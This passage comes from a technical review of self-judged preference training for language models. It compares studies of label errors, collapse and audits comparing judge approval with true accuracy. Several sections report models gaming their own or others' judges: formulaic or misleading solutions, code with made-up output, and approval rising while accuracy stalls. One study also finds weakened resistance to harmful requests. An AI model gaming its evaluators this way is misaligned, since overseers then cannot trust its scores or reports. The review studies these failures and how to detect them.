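DPO on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model, from 57.2 to 63.4 across 11 benchmarks. Before this training, its average was about the same as the 3B model's. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on answers from much larger models and on GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0. Good preference training therefore does not require answers better than the model could write itself, as long as one answer in each pair is usually better than the other.

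The size rule disagreed with GPT-4o on 19.5% of pairs. If GPT-4o's labels are treated as correct, this is the rule's error rate, and it is close to the 21% that Yuan and colleagues measured for their self-judge against human preferences. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the same pairs with GPT-4o, the model trained on the new labels averaged 62.9, so correcting the apparent errors brought no overall benefit. Many of the disagreements may have been close calls, and GPT-4o has biases of its own. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer.

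Control runs confirm that the order of the labels mattered. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model. The score fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed, and to 62.7 when the model was fine-tuned on its own answers alone. The first run resembles self-judged training in that the model never saw an answer better than its own. But the rejected answers came from a weaker model, so the preferred answers were better on average, whereas two samples from the same model are equally good on average.

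The size of that difference also affects the result. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, performance generally improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. However, training on answers from the 72B model paired with those from the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suggest this did harm because both answers were much better than what Tülu normally wrote.

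### How a consistent bias spreads

A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how strongly DPO can amplify a small but consistent difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings when asked for some. After training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, putting almost every word in bold. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1. Training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged, at 6.1.

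The model learned the direction of the difference in headings and went far beyond the number in its training examples. Headings were the intended target here, but the same could happen with a feature that a judge favours by mistake. For example, a self-judge with a slight, steady preference for longer answers could lead the model to write overly long ones, even if every answer in the training data is of reasonable length.

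The size rule seems to have introduced its own systematic error. Qwen2.5-3B, with an average resistance score of 57.6, is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model, which scores 71.1. On those prompts, the rule often labels the less safe answer as the better one. After training on these pairs, Tülu's resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, although its scores on general benchmarks improved. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the resistance score, to 79.1, so the choice of prompts probably caused part of the drop. With Llama pairs, where the larger model is more resistant, the score fell only to 82.0.

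Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a weaker teacher. Their condition for improvement shows why weak teachers can help, and why a self-judge may not:

$$(a_c-a_r)(1-a_0^2)-a_0\langle s,d\rangle>0$$

Here $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher match the ideal classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. The vector $s$ is the student's error, and $d$ is the better teacher's error minus the weaker teacher's. The first term is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers. The second term is the harm done when that difference reinforces the student's error.

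Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The first term is then about 0.10. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the second term is close to zero in a model with many parameters, and the student improves even though both teachers are less accurate. But if the better teacher's error points in the same direction as the student's and the weaker teacher's does not, the second term is about 0.38, the total is negative, and the first updates make the student worse. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, but a self-judge is more likely than an unrelated teacher to share the student's errors, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the judgments.

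## Self-judged training from weaker and stronger base models

A weak base model usually writes worse answers than a strong one and judges them less accurately, so we would expect self-judged training to fail on weak models first. In *CREAM* (ICLR 2025), Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters the same two rounds of training on their own labels. Llama-3's accuracy stayed roughly the same, while Llama-2's fell by 9 points.

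### The same two rounds for Llama-2 and Llama-3

Each model began with ordinary fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-written examples. It then wrote five answers to each prompt, ranked them, and was trained with DPO on the best and worst. The prompts included training questions from GSM8K and four multiple-choice benchmarks, three on science and one on social situations. The accuracies below are averages over the test questions of the same five benchmarks.

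The ranking used the probability ratio instead of a judging prompt, with the model before fine-tuning as the reference. In the first round, the labels therefore depended on which answers fine-tuning on the 3,400 examples had made more likely. That fine-tuning had raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for Llama-2 and 0.4 for Llama-3, so it may not have taught either model much about which answers were right.

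Wang and colleagues also trained a copy of each model on external labels. These came from InternLM2, a separate reward model, supplemented by the known answers to the training questions.

| Model and labels | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2, external labels | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-3, own labels | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
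| Llama-3, external labels | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

In the first round, both copies of Llama-2 trained on answers written by the same fine-tuned model, so the 11-point difference between them after that round must come from the labels. Llama-2 could learn a good deal from its own answers when they were ranked externally, but its own labels more than cancelled that gain. Llama-3 had less to gain. After two rounds, its own labels had added 0.5 points and the external labels 1.9, and changes this small are hard to tell from noise without repeated runs.

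Most of Llama-2's loss came in the second round, when its accuracy on the harder science questions fell from 46.7% to 34.5%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* predicts that extra rounds make the starting model matter less, but here the gap between the two models widened from 31 points to 41. Second-round losses may also have causes other than wrong labels. When Llama-3 was trained with external labels, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in the second round, which was below its accuracy before training.

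### Prompted labels on Llama-3

These results apply to labels from the model's own probabilities. Wang and colleagues separately trained Llama-3 on labels from a judging prompt, and its average accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.62% in the first round and 77.17% in the second. In the first round, accuracy fell on four of the five benchmarks, by as much as 6 points on OpenBookQA, one of the science sets, and rose by 0.1 points on GSM8K.

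The same base model's score held steady after training on one kind of self-label and fell by about 3 points after training on another. Whether a model is strong enough for self-judged training therefore depends partly on how it produces its labels.

### Forced choices between similar answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to what they call overconfident labelling. DPO needs one chosen and one rejected answer for every prompt, even if the two are equally good. In their example, people rated both answers highly, and models from different rounds ranked them differently. The label on such a pair is close to arbitrary, but DPO trains on it as if it were certain, and the arbitrary choice can carry over into the next round's ranking.

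The procedure also has a convergence proof. Choosing labels that match the model's ranking minimizes the loss for a fixed model, and training then lowers the loss for those labels, so alternating the two steps never raises it. But this loss measures only how well the model agrees with its own labels, so it can fall while accuracy falls. The proof also applies only to a fixed set of answers, whereas a real run samples new ones each round.

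Wang and colleagues tested whether the rankings were stable by having successive versions of Llama-3 rank the same answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

With ordinary self-labels, tau averaged −0.22 between the first two versions and −0.08 between the next two. The first two versions picked the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected from random rankings of five answers. A tau of −0.22 means the two versions disagreed on 61% of answer pairs. If one answer in each pair was better, one version mislabelled each of those pairs, so their error rates add up to at least 61%. If many answers were equally good, as Wang and colleagues suggest,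 fewer labels were wrong but more were arbitrary.

### Turning agreement into confidence

CREAM uses this instability to decide how far to trust the labels. In each round, the current model and the previous round's model both rank the five answers to every prompt. The method computes tau for each prompt and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and the average over all prompts is the confidence C:

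$$C=\text{average of }\frac{1+\tau}{2},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CREAM}}=C\,L+(1-C)\,\bar L$$

As before, L is the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L̄ is the loss with the label reversed. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models rank eight of those pairs the same way for every prompt, tau is 0.6 and C is 0.8. The combined loss is then lowest when the model prefers the chosen answer with probability 0.8, a margin of 1.39, whereas with an ordinary label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

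Softening the labels in this way has the same average effect as flipping a fifth of them at random. CREAM softens labels to weaken preferences that may not deserve full confidence, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues' correction restores preferences that random flips have weakened.

The table shows average accuracy after two rounds for CREAM and simpler ways of restraining the training. The margin penalty discourages moving the two answers' probabilities far apart. The fixed-softening version uses one value of C, chosen by search, instead of measuring agreement.

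| Training on the model's own labels | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| Margin penalty | 48.08 | 81.81 |
| Fixed softening | 49.95 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 50.51 | 83.37 |

With CREAM, Llama-3's accuracy rose above the 82.12% it reached with external labels. Llama-2 ended only 1.2 points above its starting accuracy, whereas external labels raised it by 10 points. Fixed softening achieved nearly all of CREAM's advantage over ordinary DPO on Llama-2. Softening the labels was enough to prevent the collapse, but it could not add information that the labels lacked.

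A further comparison suggests that Llama-2's rankings were less informative than Llama-3's. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with the external reward model instead of the previous round's model. After one round, this change raised Llama-2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% but left Llama-3's almost unchanged, at 81.6% instead of 81.7%.

Agreement between rounds is also a poor test for systematic error. A model that always ranks longer answers higher produces the same rankings every round, so its labels get full confidence. CREAM's rankings of Llama-3's answers agreed on 92% of pairs between the second and third versions, yet Wang and colleagues put ranking accuracy at no more than 70% on pairs with known preferences. Measuring agreement separately for each prompt should also have helped if agreement identified bad labels well, but that version reached 82.2% on Llama-3, about a point below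 ordinary CREAM. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise, because each estimate used only five answers.

Wang and colleagues give CREAM's first-round agreement, C, as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another. If C was 0.39, the loss trained the model slightly towards the answers it had ranked worst. Their published code may explain the lower figure. In that round, the initial model's score for an answer is its log-probability, while the fine-tuned model's score is its own log-probability minus the initial model's, so the two rankings will tend to oppose each other even if the model's preferences are stable. Some of CREAM's first-round benefit may therefore come from weaker training rather than from a sound estimate of which labels to trust. Multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25 also improved slightly on ordinary self-labels, reaching 81.3% on Llama-3 after one round.

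### What the two Llamas leave open

Llama-2 may have collapsed because, as the weaker base model, it made more labelling errors, which destroyed the gains. Its higher error rate is an inference, since Wang and colleagues do not compare the two models' label error rates. The models also differ in pretraining data, instruction tuning and the answers they write, which could also explain the collapse.

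Results from two more models make the pattern less tidy. The table shows how average accuracy changed over two rounds with ordinary self-labels.

| Model | Before | After two rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B without chat tuning | 34.52 | 35.55 | +1.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 49.35 | 40.08 | −9.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 55.41 | 49.33 | −6.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.24 | 80.71 | +0.5 |

Starting accuracy alone does not predict which models collapse, since the model that started lowest did not. Its low score probably reflects trouble following instructions more than a lack of knowledge, because it answered 51% of the GSM8K problems but only 31% of the easier science questions. Accuracy fell in both Llama-2 models and held steady in both Llama-3 models, so the cause may be a difference between the two families, such as how well their probabilities track correctness.

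The stronger model, Llama-3, also got worse with more self-labelled rounds, but later than the weaker model did. Its average dropped to 79.3% after three rounds, 75.6% after four and 68.6% after five. With CREAM, it was still 82.7% after five.

The external labels are also an imperfect control, because they drew on the answers to training questions from the same benchmarks used for testing. Llama-2's 10-point gain therefore combines the effect of a better judge with the effect of being shown which answers were correct. A reward model without those answers might have helped much less.

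### Varying the accuracy of one model's verdicts

The second step, from wrong labels to lost gains, is easier to test because the base model can stay the same. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts on whether its answers were safe, and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. The model initially agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of its answers, and GPT-5 gave those answers an average quality of 89.9%.

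Zhu and colleagues then reversed some correct verdicts, or corrected some wrong ones, and trained for three rounds. Training on the unaltered verdicts raised quality to 92.2%, and training on the best corrected set raised it to 95.6%. When reversals cut the initial agreement to 80.6%, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% agreement, it fell to 11.6%.

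A loss at 72% agreement seems surprising, because randomly flipping fewer than half the labels should weaken a preference without reversing it. The loss may have occurred because most of the answers were already good. If GPT-5 rated answers only as safe or unsafe, a judge that called every answer safe would agree with it 89.9% of the time, more often than the model did. To provide a useful training signal, the judge must accept safe answers more often than unsafe ones, which overall agreement doesn't measure.

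For example, a hypothetical judge that accepts 92% of safe answers and 79% of unsafe ones would agree with GPT-5 on about 85% of the answers. After 15% of its correct verdicts are reversed, it accepts 78% of safe answers and 82% of unsafe ones. It now accepts unsafe answers slightly more often than safe ones, although it still agrees with GPT-5 72% of the time. This example shows why Zhu and colleagues' turning point should not serve as a general threshold. In their own tests, the turning point shifted when they used Llama-3.2-3B.

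Two runs separated the effect of wrong labels from that of the feedback loop. One kept the judge frozen while the answering model trained, and the other let the model judge with its updated parameters. Both shared the same first update. At 72.1% initial agreement, quality then fell by another 12.8 points in the self-judging run and by 0.1 with the frozen judge. Most of the later damage came from the judge getting worse. Llama-2's small loss in its first round and much larger loss in its second fit this account, although its labels came from probabilities rather than verdicts.

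### Logic puzzles from 1 to 12 billion parameters

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured both steps in the same models. They used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Each puzzle has one correct solution, so the researchers could check every label. They trained instruction-tuned models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

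In the simpler of the two methods, the model wrote eight solutions to a puzzle and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as correct if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct", and as incorrect if at least 60% were "incorrect". The method discarded the rest. DPO then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had labelled correct to those it had labelled incorrect.

The second method also had the model criticise its solution and rewrite it, up to four times. If the verdict changed from incorrect to correct, the old and new versions formed a preference pair. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, along with results for DPO on true labels.

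| Model | Before | Own verdicts | Feedback and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

Labelling errors cancelled the gains for the 1B model. Training on true labels raised its accuracy by 4.7 points, so it could learn from its own solutions, but training on its own verdicts lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Requiring 80% of the verdicts to agree turned this loss into a gain of only 0.6 points. Self-judged training gave the 4B and 12B models about 60% of the gain they got from true labels, and Qwen2.5 7B about 16%. Since the 4B model got a larger share than the 7B model, ability on the task seems to matter more than size.

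Qi and colleagues also tested the Gemma judges on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, the 4B model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the incorrect ones. The 1B model accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions, so its verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions, while the 1B model accepted 18 and 11. The 4B model had become a much better judge as well as a better solver. With only 50 solutions of each kind, the initial difference between the models could be due to chance, but the 4B model's initial advantage is consistent with the training results.

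Revision added another source of error. One revision by the 4B model changed 27 of 100 solutions from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. For the 1B model, Qi and colleagues report that harmful changes were nearly as common as helpful ones, especially on harder puzzles. This helps explain why revision left the 1B model's accuracy at 7.8% while the 12B model almost matched training on true labels. But revision also produces new answers, so these results depend on how well a model criticises and rewrites as well as how well it judges.

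Repeating the simpler method brought the 4B model to 43.3% after two rounds. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for a third round. One reached 44.1%, but the other three ended below 43.3%, so it is doubtful that the third round helped. Using true labels instead of the model's verdicts in the second round gave 53.2%. None of these runs collapsed as Llama-3's eventually did, but they were shorter, and using 16 verdicts per solution removes much of the random error.

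### Weak and strong bases with weak and strong judges

An experiment needs to pair weak and strong base models with both weak and strong judges to separate the effect of the base from that of the judge. Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) did this in *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, using models that outline organs in medical images. They trained weak bases on fewer labelled scans than strong ones, and varied the judges in the same way.

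For each unlabelled scan, the base model proposed several outlines. A separate model, the judge, drew its own outline and scored each proposal by its overlap with that outline. DPO trained the base model to prefer the top-scoring proposal to a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The table gives the share of pairs labelled the wrong way round and the overlap with experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The late score is an average over the last six passes through the data. It comes from different scans than the other scores, so comparisons with them are approximate.

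| Scans | Base | Judge | Wrong labels (%) | Before | Best | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Weak | Weak | 11.1 | 0.558 | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| Chest X-rays | Weak | Strong | 6.9 | 0.558 | 0.696 | 0.679 |
| Chest X-rays | Strong | Weak | 20.0 | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.729 |
| Chest X-rays | Strong | Strong | 20.0 | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.743 |
| Heart MRI | Weak | Weak | 33.1 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.482 |
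| Heart MRI | Weak | Strong | 12.6 | 0.573 | 0.716 | 0.695 |
| Heart MRI | Strong | Weak | 29.5 | 0.676 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| Heart MRI | Strong | Strong | 11.4 | 0.676 | 0.741 | 0.720 |

A stronger judge helped both the weak and the strong base models on both sets of scans. With a weak judge on heart scans, the early gains disappeared and the late scores fell below the starting ones. Kalisch and colleagues chose the judges separately for each base, because a strong base produces similar, high-quality proposals that are harder to rank. On chest X-rays, a judge trained on six scans counts as strong for the weak base and weak for the strong one. With that amount of judge training, the weak base improved by 0.138 with 6.9% of labels wrong, while the strong base improved by only 0.015 with 20% wrong. A better base can therefore make a given judge less accurate and leave less room for improvement.

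The result depended on more than the error rate. For the strong base model on X-rays, 20% of the labels were wrong with either judge, but the model gained more from the strong judge, whose top choices were better on average. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss gave little or no improvement over ordinary DPO, as one would expect if the judges' errors followed patterns in the scans instead of being random.

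*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes a partly crossed experiment that trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO and several frozen judges. The judges were separate from the models being trained, so the experiment contains no self-judging loop. No judge produced a clear gain in accuracy on new problems, and weak judges caused large losses. With a 1.5B judge from the same family, accuracy fell from 33% to 9% for the smaller model and from 61% to 43% for the larger one. With a 7B judge, both models finished with the same accuracy they started with.

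Training on true labels raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the 0.5B model no detectable gain, so labelling errors may not explain why the 0.5B model did not improve with the 7B judge's labels.

A full test of self-judging would train Llama-2 and Llama-3 each on its own answers three times, once with its own labels, once with the other model's labels and once with labels from an answer key. If Llama-2 improved with Llama-3's labels and Llama-3 declined with Llama-2's, the judge would be the main cause of the difference. If Llama-2 declined with either model's labels but improved with the answer key, neither model would be a good enough judge of Llama-2's answers.

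## Audits that compare the self-judge's scores with the truth

Most of the experiments so far tested trained models on questions with known answers. But people often choose self-judging because they lack such answers, so they have only the judge's scores. Those scores tend to rise during training whether or not the model's answers improve.

Suppose a judge is too ready to approve solutions that end with a confident check of the result. Training on its verdicts makes such endings more common, and the judge then gives the new answers higher scores. The same error affects both the training labels and the evaluation scores, and new test questions don't fix this if the same judge marks them.

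*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The training record (the prompts, answers, verdicts and anything computed from them) would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct, so no method that uses only the record can detect the errors. In one experiment, a small model had to replace the digits in a sequence, and the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt also contained a wrong answer that would pass. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

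Finding such errors requires outside information. For this, an audit uses a set of correct answers that neither the model nor the judge ever sees.

### Approval rose while accuracy stayed flat

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) audited Qwen3 models that trained on their own verdicts about GSM8K answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then graded each answer separately, given the question, the final answer and the reasoning. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. DPO trained the model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one for the same question.

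Zhou then compared the model's answers to 1,319 test questions with the hidden answer key. Over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not clearly change.

The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. In the run for which Zhou gives full details, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 31 percentage points to 6.

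The judge and the writer were the same model, so the judge might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the later answers to 128 of the questions. The frozen copy still accepted a larger share of wrong answers, 89% compared with 65% earlier, so the answers had changed. The newly accepted errors were shorter on average than the earlier ones and no more elaborate. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

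Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. Training therefore exploited weaknesses that several judges share.

### The difference between approval and accuracy

With a, r and w defined as before (accuracy, and the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers), the overall acceptance rate p is

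$$p=ar+(1-a)w,\qquad p-a=(1-a)\,w-a(1-r)$$

The difference p − a is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. Before training, it was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51, so the judge was already overstating accuracy by about 51 percentage points.

Because w cannot exceed 1 and rejected correct answers only reduce the difference,

$$p-a\le 1-a$$

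This ceiling follows from the fact that no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. Only the measurements show how close training brings the difference to the ceiling. For the 4B model on the full test set, the ceiling was 79.1 points and the difference reached 73.5.

A weaker model has more opportunities for false approval because more of its answers are wrong. The table gives accuracy before training in percent, and the ceiling and the final difference in percentage points. The first four rows use the 128-question audit, whose questions were slightly easier for the 4B model than those in the full test set.

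| Model and task | Accuracy before | Ceiling | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 18.0 | 82.0 | 63.5 |
| 4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 30.5 | 69.5 | 60.9 |
| 8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| 14B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 42.2 | 57.8 | 53.1 |
| 4B, maths, reasoning allowed | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

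When the 4B model could reason, the difference was small because there were few wrong answers left to accept, though the judge still accepted 54% of them after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the difference was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

Zhou produced the low accuracies on purpose by switching off the model's thinking mode and requiring a fixed format that put the final answer before the reasoning. This made most answers wrong without changing the questions, so the 20% accuracy is a poor measure of what a 4B model can normally do. A model that fails because the questions are too hard might behave differently.

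Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B with full reasoning solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. When it judged its own programs, its acceptance rate was 27.5 points higher than its accuracy. Zhou then used the judge to pick the best of 16 programs for each problem. The judge's approval rate for these picks was 59 points higher than their true pass rate, and the picks were hardly better than programs chosen at random.

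Models do not always learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during training. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five.

### What the training pairs contained

The acceptance rates describe verdicts on single answers, so they are not label error rates for preference pairs. Suppose the initial judge's verdicts on two answers are independent. When one answer is correct and the other wrong, the judge accepts only the correct one 33.6% of the time and only the wrong one 2.3% of the time. About 7% of the mixed pairs that reach training therefore carry the wrong label, a lower error rate than most of the judges in earlier sections had.

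But most of the model's answers were wrong, so most pairs contained no correct answer. If every question were equally hard, about 70% of the training pairs would consist of two wrong answers, one that the judge accepted and one that it rejected. Real questions vary in difficulty, which probably makes the share higher. The model learns from such pairs which wrong answers the judge accepts. This may explain why false approval grew so much even though few labels were reversed.

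In a control experiment, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but used the answer key to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the difference between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Self-judging therefore cancelled a small gain in accuracy, but its main effect was to make wrong answers more acceptable to the judge.

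### Making the judge answer first

The standard judging prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. With a stricter prompt, which required the judge to work out the answer before scoring and to reject the candidate when unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then kept the candidate in view but required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the candidate only if they matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answers were correct 97% of the time.

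If the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Let s be the share of these problems that the judge solves. Then

$$w\le 1-s$$

The 4B model solved about 93% of the problems without seeing a candidate answer, so a judge working independently should accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. Under the stricter prompt, the judge accepted 71.9%, which suggests that it was copying or rationalising the answer in front of it.

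Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason more. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and had reasoning switched on.

Zhou also trained the 4B model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during the audits, but the model's accuracy barely changed.

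It also depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. A judge that solves only 30% of problems could accept up to 70% of wrong answers and still stay within the limit. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the 8B judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points when it picked from 16 programs. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overstatement grew from 59 to 64 points.

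Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search repeatedly generated short Python programs and kept the ones the judge scored highest. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own program before scoring, no programs scored well and then failed the tests. On another task, the judge's own program was wrong, and false approvals rose from 37 and 41 in two runs to 50 and 75. The study was small, with four tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges.

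Gozel also had each judge attempt the tasks beforehand. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the first task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it once. With ordinary judging, Haiku wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs. A judge's results on a few trial problems with known answers may therefore indicate its reliability better than its size does.

In Zhou's main experiment, the model was about 20% accurate as a writer and 93% accurate when it solved the problems as a judge, because only the writing was restricted. If it had worked the same way in both roles, it would often have repeated its own mistakes and accepted them, so acceptance would have meant little more than that two attempts agreed, as in majority voting. The method also needs final answers that can be matched exactly, which most open-ended tasks lack.

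### A longer run that improved and then collapsed

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had far more success at first. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a version of GRPO. They asked the same model, with its current parameters, whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes".

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the answer key. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to format the final answer correctly, but the self-judge was clearly useful. Unlike Zhou's model, this one could reason step by step, so it produced more correct answers for training to reinforce.

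When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer or described it as the only logical conclusion. One question asked how much more a customer whose order came to $15 had to spend to reach an $18 minimum. The correct answer was $3, but the model gave 12 as the answer at the start, put the total at $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

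Putting the correct answer into a small share of the judging prompts prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did. Adding three frozen models from other families to the judging did not prevent the collapse.

The reward is logarithmic, which may explain why so few checks were enough. If a misleading solution raises the probability of "yes" from 90% to 99%, the reward grows by about 0.1. If the judge can see the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1% probability of "yes", the reward is about −6.9. A rare check can therefore outweigh many small gains from misleading the judge.

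Other training methods have needed more outside help. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a majority-voting experiment from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Telling cancellation from exploitation

Flat accuracy can have two quite different causes. Random errors may have cancelled what the correct labels taught, or the model may have learned to produce the wrong answers that its judge accepts. The acceptance rates can help to tell these apart. If the errors are random, r and w stay fixed as the model changes, so acceptance can rise only when accuracy does:

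$$\Delta p=(r-w)\,\Delta a$$

In Zhou's experiment, r − w started at 0.313 and acceptance rose by 22 points. If the error rates had stayed fixed, accuracy would have had to rise by about 71 points to produce that increase. Accuracy did not rise at all, so random error cannot explain the result.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding each to a perfect checker of decimal sums. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted approached 100% within about 50 steps, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed.

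The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true result produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but a worse final model. A single audit before training can therefore miss the problem. An audit repeated during training can look for these differences:

| Measurement | Random error | Learned exploitation |
|---|---|---|
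| Acceptance of wrong answers | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Acceptance and accuracy | Rise or stall together | Acceptance rises while accuracy stalls or falls |
| Original judge, grading later answers | Accepts wrong ones as often as before | Accepts more of them |
| Longer training on fresh answers | Accuracy improves or levels off | Accuracy stalls or falls |

If the current judge accepts more wrong answers but the original judge does not, the judge has become worse without the answers becoming more misleading. A training run on true labels shows whether there was any gain for labelling errors to cancel.

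An audit should report r and w separately. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of errors in an arithmetic experiment while holding the total fixed. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from correct ones. They also recommend measuring how closely the reward follows the model's confidence, because a close link reinforces confident mistakes.

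A steady w does not prove that the errors are random. The software tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* made systematic errors, but the share of faulty programs did not grow when training ran twice as long.

An audit also needs enough wrong answers to estimate w precisely. With 128 questions and 30% accuracy, about 90 answers are wrong, which is enough to estimate w to within about 10 percentage points and detect a rise from 65% to 89%. At 84% accuracy, the same audit contains only about 20 wrong answers and the margin is about 20 points, so auditing a stronger model to the same precision takes several times as many questions.

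## Training runs in which self-judging helped, and methods for reducing its errors

Self-judged training has also produced large gains, some with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. In most of these runs, researchers first taught the model to judge or combined many verdicts on each answer, instead of relying on single verdicts from an untrained judge.

### Teaching the model to judge

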